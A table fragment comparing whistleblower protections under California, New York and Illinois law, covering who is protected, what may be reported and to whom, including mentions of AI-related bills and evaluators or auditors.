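| California, section 1102.5 | Any employee | A suspected violation of state, federal or local law | Any government or law enforcement agency, including another state's attorney general |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Certification or registration alone gives an evaluator or auditor no protection | An auditing company's employee can use section 1102.5 for suspected violations | As under section 1102.5 |
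| New York, section 740 | Current and former employees, and self-employed contractors | A suspected violation, including of the RAISE Act from 2027, or a substantial and specific danger | A public body, including an attorney general, usually after telling a supervisor |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Employees | A suspected violation, including of SB 315, or a substantial and specific danger | A government or law enforcement agency, including an attorney general |
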